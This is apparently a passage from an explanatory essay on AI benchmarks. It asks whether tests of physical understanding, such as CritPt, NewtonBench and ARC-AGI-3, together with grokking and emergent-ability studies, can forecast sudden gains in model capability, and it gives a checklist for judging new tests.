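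An approximation can give a nearly correct value but still get the response to a change wrong. For a pair of electrons on two neighbouring sites, an energy gap J depends on how readily the electrons hop, t, and how strongly they repel each other, U. A standard approximation is J ≈ 4t²/U. At t/U = 0.1, it overestimates the gap by 3.9%, which would be within a 5% limit. It also implies that 1% more hopping widens the gap by 2%, when the true figure is 1.93%. Nee and colleagues allow an error of 0.05 percentage points in this figure, so the approximation fails with an error of 0.07.

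They then trained small neural networks to predict the gap. An ordinary network had a typical error of 0.14% within the training range, but 52.3% when all the energies were much larger and the ratio t/U stayed in the same range. This is little more than a change of units, since multiplying both t and U by a hundred multiplies J by a hundred. A network with this rule built in had an error of only 0.08%, but when t/U moved outside the training range, it typically never got both the gap and its response right. Passing the scale test therefore didn't mean that it had learned the rest of the law.

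The last example concerns cause and effect. In an invented system, a quantity Z raises Y, but a third quantity raises Z and lowers Y by more than Z raises it. A straight-line fit of Y against Z has a slope of −0.97 and accounts for about 91% of the variation in Y. Forcing Z up by 1 raises Y by 2, so the fit predicts observations well but gets the direction of an intervention's effect wrong.

The proposal is sensible, but so far it relies on small systems whose answers the researchers can calculate exactly. Nee and colleagues have written 256 prompts for language models, based on 128 systems, but report no results from any language model. The prompts supply the physical model, so a good score would show that a language model can work out where an approximation holds, not that it can find the law.

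### A checklist for a new test

1. Work out what a program would score if it always gave the most obvious answer.
2. Look for tasks that every model failed, and ask whether an expert who knew the answer could confirm it within the same budget.
3. Compare the date on which the answers became public with the dates of the models.
4. Find out how people did, and whether they had the same information and time.
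5. Check who made the judge, and how often it agreed with experts on right answers and on wrong ones.
6. Turn percentages into counts, and count separate tasks as well as runs.
7. Note the prompt, tools and budget before comparing a score with one from another paper.
8. Read the full record of at least one success and one failure.
9. Write down which quantity the model got right, over what range, and whether anyone tested it outside that range.

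## Whether the results can forecast sudden gains in capability

A well-made test shows what a model can do now, but tests of physical understanding might also help forecasters predict what the next model will do. Suppose a model answers questions about orbits, tides and falling bodies with a separate rule of thumb for each. If further training replaces these rules with the law of gravity, the model should get better at all three at about the same time. A tester who could see the law forming inside the model would know about this sudden gain before it appeared in ordinary scores.

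The argument has four steps:

1. A model can move from many separate heuristics to one law.
2. The move is quick compared with the time between tests.
3. Every task that the law governs then improves together.
4. Some test detects the change before ordinary scores rise.

### What counts as sudden

A gain in capability is *discontinuous* if it is much larger than the earlier trend predicted for that period. In *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), Katja Grace measured this by converting a jump into years of progress at the earlier rate. If a score has been rising by g points a month and then rises by Δ points in T months, it ends up Δ/g − T months ahead of its trend. For example, a score that had risen by 2 points a month and then gained 20 points in two months would be 20/2 − 2 = 8 months ahead.

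Whether the results can forecast a sudden gain depends on the scale used to measure it. Going from 1% to 2% correct answers is a gain of one percentage point, but also a doubling. Many statisticians prefer *log-odds*, ln[p/(1 − p)], where p is the share of correct answers. On this scale, going from 1% to 2% is about as large a gain as going from 50% to 67%. A gain can be discontinuous in percentage points and ordinary in log-odds, so a forecaster has to choose the scale before seeing the result.

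### Grokking in small networks

The best evidence for the first two steps comes from very small networks. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained transformers with about 400,000 parameters on tables of clock arithmetic, in which numbers start again from zero after reaching a fixed value. In one experiment, they trained a network on half of the table for division on a clock of 97 numbers. Within 1,000 training steps, it answered nearly all of that half correctly. It got almost none of the other half right until about step 100,000, and took close to a million steps to get nearly all of it right.

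Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what changes inside such a network. Their network learned to add numbers that wrap around at 113, as hours do at 12, so 60 + 70 gives 17. After training, it turned each number into an angle and added the angles. On a circle divided into 113 equal parts, 60 lies at 191.2° and 70 at 223.0°. Together they make 414.2°, which is one full turn plus 54.2°, the position of 17. The network combined the angles using the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and related identities. It used a handful of circles, each with a different angle between consecutive numbers.

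Once Nanda and colleagues knew this, they could follow the algorithm through training with two measures. The first was how well the network performed using only the part of its output that came from those circles. The second was how much worse it performed on the training examples with that part removed. Removing it does little harm if the network is using memorised answers.

The network memorised its examples in the first 1,400 passes through the data. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400 it developed the angle method, but its error on unseen sums stayed high. By about pass 14,000 it had lost its memorised answers and the error on unseen sums had fallen sharply. So for thousands of passes the internal measures showed progress that the ordinary test score didn't.

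This is the pattern the forecasting argument depends on, but Nanda and colleagues could build the measures only after they had reverse-engineered the finished network. They also could not predict when the collapse would come. The collapse was less abrupt than it looks on the usual graphs, since the last stage took 4,600 passes, about a third of all the training up to that point. Power and colleagues plotted their steps on a logarithmic axis, where the 900,000 steps between 100,000 and 1,000,000 take up the same space as the 900 steps between 100 and 1,000.

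Physics has an advantage here because a tester who trains a network on springs or orbits already knows the law, and so could define the internal measures before training starts. The matrix exponential that Kantamneni and colleagues found in their spring networks would be a good candidate. Testers can't do this for a law that nobody knows, or for a general ability such as designing experiments.

Liu and colleagues call the change from ellipses to forces in the orbit networks a phase transition. It isn't grokking, because each context length had its own network and no single network went through the change. If one network had switched from ellipses to forces during training, its ordinary score might have fallen, since the force-based networks were worse at long-range prediction.

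### Many small jumps can make a smooth curve

In grokking experiments, a network trains on the same small table thousands of times, whereas a large language model trains on most of its text only once or a few times. Still, there is some evidence that similar changes occur at larger scale. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues found in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that, during a short window early in training, language models of many sizes develop circuits for continuing repeated patterns and become sharply better at using earlier text.

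In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for grokking in the checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter language model and found that it happened at different times for different groups of training data. They could track it without a test set by measuring how the model routed examples through its components. The routes became more similar across examples after the training error had levelled off.

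Sudden gains in individual skills may never add up to a jump in overall capability if they happen at different times. Suppose a model acquires 1,000 skills, each in an instant, at random times over a year. The total rises by about 83 skills a month, in nearly a straight line. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that something similar explains why the overall error of language models falls so smoothly with size.

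A jump caused by learning one law may also be too narrow to show up on a broad test. If 2% of a test's questions depend on gravity, and a model goes from answering half of them correctly to answering all of them correctly, its total score rises by one percentage point. The third step of the argument could therefore be true of gravity and still help little in forecasting general capability.

### Jumps that come from the scoring rule

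Sudden gains also appear when researchers compare models of different sizes. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it, larger ones have it, and nobody could have predicted this by extrapolating from the smaller ones. In one of their examples, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero on short arithmetic problems, but scores rose steeply at that size.

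Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring often creates the jump. For example, an answer to an addition problem counts as right only if every digit is right. When they gave credit for each correct digit, the same models improved smoothly. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under two scoring rules that give no credit for a nearly right answer.

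If a task needs ten correct steps and each step succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of completing the task is p¹⁰.

| Success of each step | Success of the whole task |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | 3% |
| 0.75 | 6% |
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.85 | 20% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |

Suppose the success rate of each step rises by 0.05 every six months. A forecaster who draws a straight line through the first three totals would predict about 23% a year and a half after the third, but the true figure is 60%. By the measure above, the score is nearly five years ahead of its trend, even though the model improved at a steady pace throughout.

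The forecaster could have avoided the error by taking the tenth root of each total, which gives back 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80. But this requires knowing the number of steps, and it assumes that the steps are independent, which is often untrue in real tests. CritPt's physics problems have an average of 2.7 checkpoints each. GPT-5 solved 20% of the checkpoints when it had the right answers to the preceding ones. If each problem were a chain of independent checkpoints, GPT-5 would have solved about 1.3% of the full problems (0.2^2.7), but it solved 5.7%. Its successes probably clustered in the problems that suited it. Such clustering makes the total rise less steeply than the table suggests.

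A stricter rule has the opposite effect. The Decoder describes a version of the CritPt score that counts a problem only if the model solves it in at least four of five attempts. Every model's score fell sharply under this rule. A model that solves a problem half the time has a 19% chance of meeting it, and one that solves the problem 80% of the time has a 74% chance.

### Replies to the mirage argument

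The scoring rule doesn't explain every jump. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by their error at predicting text instead of by their size. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until that error fell below a certain value, and then improved. The researchers found the same pattern with scores that give partial credit.

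An engineer who needs the right answer may have no use for a model that gets nine of ten steps right, so she cares about the rise from 3% to 60%. That jump in usefulness is real even if its cause is gradual. A gradual cause also helps forecasters, because it is the kind they can extrapolate.

The share of correct formulas could rise at the same rate whether a model is adopting a new law or accumulating small improvements, but a tester can look at the wrong answers to tell which is happening. Suppose each model makes a hundred attempts to find the exponent of inverse-cube gravity. If the answers scatter widely around 3 and the scatter narrows from one model to the next, the improvement is gradual. If the answers cluster at the textbook value of 2 and at 3, and more of them fall at 3 with each new model, the models are switching from one rule to another.

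### All-or-nothing scores in tests of discovery

Several tests of discovery use rules that hide gradual progress. In *DiscoverPhysics*, for example, a model passes a world only if its error is below 0.1 and its explanation is good enough. When Yu and colleagues replaced the plain agent with EpiCompass, Muse Glimmer's average error on this test fell from 118 to 0.38, but its pass rate rose only from 0% to 3%, or one run in 33. If a later change reduced the error from 0.38 to 0.05 and the explanations were good enough, the pass rate could rise sharply.

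Continuous scores can mislead too. An average error of 118 probably comes from a few programs that sent particles far off course, so most of the improvement may come from avoiding those large errors. The average can also miss real changes. Gemini 3.7 Flash passed 15% of runs instead of 6% with a different method, which tries to refute the agent's hypothesis before the agent submits, but its average error stayed at 0.12. The median error, or the share of runs below several limits, would be a safer guide.

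On NewtonBench, the size of the gain depended on the starting point. The table compares the plain agent with EpiCompass, both using Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

| Task | Plain agent | EpiCompass | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy law, measured directly | 86.1% | 92.6% | 6.5 | 0.7 |
| Medium law, complex system | 21.3% | 43.5% | 22.2 | 1.0 |
| Hard law, complex system | 3.7% | 11.1% | 7.4 | 1.2 |

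The medium tasks gained three times as many percentage points as the hard ones, but the hard tasks gained slightly more in log-odds. A modest improvement in log-odds changes a score a lot when the score is near the middle of its range, which is one reason test scores seem to stay flat for a year and then rise sharply.

Scores that combine two conditions can jump for reasons unrelated to physics. In the LongChang rooms, Claude Opus 5 named the altered law in 16.7% of runs but was credited with no discoveries, because *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* also required evidence for every claim in a report. A successor that wrote shorter, more careful reports might raise the discovery rate from 0% to 16.7% without naming the law more often. Separate scores for the two conditions would help forecasters anticipate such a jump.

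### CritPt: a fast rise and then a slow one

CritPt has the longest record of repeated scores among tests related to physics. The table starts with the first results from Zhu and colleagues, then gives the top score on the original problems from The Decoder's report, *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, Hugging Face's *physics-intern* (2026), AnotherWrapper's *CritPt* (2026) and Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark*, in that order. All the scores are for models without tools.

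| Date | Leading model | Score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | GPT-5 | 5.7% | −2.8 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 9.1% | −2.3 |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 | 11.6% | −2.0 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 30.6% | −0.8 |
| October 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | −0.7 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 35.7% | −0.6 |

The score rose 19 points between January and May, after rising 6 in the previous four months, which looks like a jump. This put it about nine months ahead of its earlier trend when measured in points, but only about two months ahead in log-odds. The readings also leave out the models released in between, so the rise may have come in several steps. GPT-5.5 Pro ran at its maximum reasoning effort, so some of the gain may come from using more computing power on each problem.

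After May the score hardly moved for five months. The published percentages are consistent with 350 attempts (70 problems, five times each). If so, the gain from 30.6% to 32.3% was six more correct answers. The rise to 35.7% in November is also hard to interpret, because Artificial Analysis lists the same model at 35.7%, 35.4% and 32.9% in different reasoning settings, and the lowest is barely above October's best. A forecaster extending the spring's pace of nearly 5 points a month would have predicted about 60% by November.

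The spring rise is also unlikely to have come from learning one new law. The 71 problems come from eleven fields of physics, and 33 of them cover more than one field. Better calculation or longer reasoning is a more likely cause of improvement across that range than a better grasp of any particular law.

The series of CritPt scores may not continue much longer, because the test now has a revised version in which models can run code. Access to code nearly doubled GPT-5's score in the original experiments, so scores could jump between the old and new versions even if no model had improved. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company's overall index now uses only the 40 hardest of the 70 revised problems.

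That index shows how misleading such changes can be. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 led it with a score of 51. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) put GPT-6 Astra at 53. The company had replaced or revised tests in between, so the 2-point difference does not reliably measure progress over those eight months. On the same version of the index, Astra scored 6 points more than its immediate predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

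### NewtonBench: no usable series

Researchers have repeated NewtonBench, but the scores don't establish a trend because the test setup changed. In October 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash recovered 48.3% of the altered laws without a tool for running code and 37.6% with one. In November 2026, Yu and colleagues reported 37.7% for Gemini 3.7 Flash with their plain agent. This might mean that a year of development in the same product line brought no improvement, or that the new agent software or the new judge lowered the later model's score by several points.

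The highest published score without such software is still GPT-5's 72.9%, from the first paper. If a 2026 flagship model scored 95%, nobody could tell whether the ability had grown steadily or suddenly, because the models released in between have no published scores.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the steady index

The largest jump of 2026 came on ARC-AGI-3, which puts an agent in small invented games without telling it the rules or the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists the abilities the test requires, including turning raw observations into a model that predicts what will happen next. Because of this requirement, the test closely resembles tests with hidden laws, even though it isn't about physics.

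The best score was 0.50% when the test came out in March 2026, according to ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5*. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in early September with the standard software ARC Prize uses for comparisons.

The score rose by about 7 percentage points a month before July and about 24 a month after, but in log-odds the rate barely changed, from 1.1 a month to 1.0. Two intervals are far too few to establish a trend, and a score of 0.50% depends on a handful of successes. Still, the figures are consistent with ability improving steadily on a test where a small improvement makes a large difference to the score.

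The software used to run the model affected the score as much as the choice of model did. On the day of the 62.7% result, ARC Prize also reported that Astra scored 99.9% with an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long sessions. That 37-point increase is larger than the gap between Astra and Claude Opus 5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* cites the higher score and describes the test as saturated. If that is right, ARC-AGI-3 can't measure the next sudden gain, whatever its cause.

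General capability rose much more evenly. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into its Epoch Capabilities Index. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the top score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, nearly twice as fast as before. A later update gives 14 points a year. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, so these rates imply a top score of about 165 or 166 in September 2026. Epoch's page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a score of 167, one or two months ahead of the trend.

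Astra's sudden gain on ARC-AGI-3 also didn't come with a gain in physics. In October its CritPt score was 31.7%, slightly below its predecessor's 32.3%. In the LongChang rooms, which come without instructions, as ARC-AGI-3 does, it made a discovery in only one run in six. If learning the rules of unfamiliar worlds were a single ability that Astra had suddenly acquired, it should have done better there. The comparison isn't decisive, because LongChang requires a written report with evidence, while ARC-AGI-3 requires only good play.

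### Did any test give warning?

No one seems to have published a forecast of a jump in capability based on a test of physical understanding. The studies of orbits, surprise, video and altered laws cover only models that existed at the time. Some include speculation about future systems, but none gives a date, a test and an expected score that could be checked.

The NewtonBench results look like a warning of Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 only in hindsight, because the earlier evidence also supported the opposite prediction. By October 2025, eleven months before Astra's result, GPT-5 was recovering over 90% of NewtonBench's easy laws when it could measure them directly. That might have been an early sign that models were learning to infer unfamiliar rules from experiments. But the best score on ARC-AGI-3 was still 0.50% in March 2026, which someone could equally have cited as proof that success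 on NewtonBench doesn't carry over.

The rate of progress on Epoch's index nearly doubled in 2024, the kind of change forecasters would want to predict. This was another missed opportunity, because most of the tests with altered laws didn't exist then, and there is no record of whether scores on them changed before the index did.

### What a usable forecast would need

Before OpenAI finished training GPT-4, it recorded a prediction of how often the model would solve a set of programming problems, based on results from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the prediction was accurate for most groups of problems. OpenAI extrapolated the average logarithm of the success rate on each problem, which changes more smoothly than the raw success rate, and left out the 15 hardest problems.

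Another method is to train a weak model briefly on a task before testing it. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that this brings forward the point at which the model's score starts to rise. They used this to predict, in some cases, whether models trained with up to four times as much computing power would succeed without the extra training. The method could be tried on altered laws, but predicting only up to four times the computing power would give little advance warning.

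For tests of physical laws, a forecast would need at least the following:

- **One test across many checkpoints.** A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved during training. Outsiders usually see only a few finished models a year from each company, which is too few to tell a jump from a slope. One checkpoint isn't enough either. When Liu and colleagues trained networks on too little data, the internal map of positions improved at first and then got worse, so the result depended on when they looked.
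- **Continuous scores for each part of the task.** For altered gravity, these could be the error in the exponent, the share of informative experiments and the error of the final program.
- **Fixed software, budget and judge.** The 15 points that EpiCompass added on NewtonBench and the 37 that an adapter added on ARC-AGI-3 are larger than many of the gains a forecaster would want to predict.
- **A prediction written down in advance**, with a date, a threshold and a simple rival, such as the forecast that the earlier trend will continue.

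The prediction should also name tasks that will not improve. A tester might predict that once the typical error in the exponent falls below 0.1 on one set of gravity problems, the model's score on orbits, tides and falling bodies will rise by at least 20 points within two checkpoints, while its score on equally hard problems about light will rise by less than 5. If all the scores rise together, the model has just become better at tests. Testing such a prediction would directly check the third step in the argument, which none of the published score histories does.

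Extrapolating from small experiments is risky even when the fit is excellent. Liu and colleagues' formula for the error in a network's map of positions fitted their small sine-wave networks very closely. For the original orbit experiment, with 20 billion tokens and 7,000 bins, the formula gives an error (1 − R²) of about 0.0000001, but the real network's error was 0.14. The two experiments used different data, and Liu and colleagues saw the improvement slow down when they scaled up their own networks, which a forecaster could not have known from the small networks alone.

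Even a good warning signal would raise many false alarms, because sudden gains are rare. Suppose 1 in 20 intervals between checkpoints contains a jump, and a test correctly warns of 80% of the jumps but also gives a false warning for 10% of the ordinary intervals. In 1,000 intervals there would be 40 correct warnings and 95 false ones, so only about 30% of warnings would be followed by a jump. Measuring a test's rates of correct and false warnings takes dozens of real jumps. Researchers can collect these from small networks with little compute, but for the largest models, only the companies that train them have the checkpoints.
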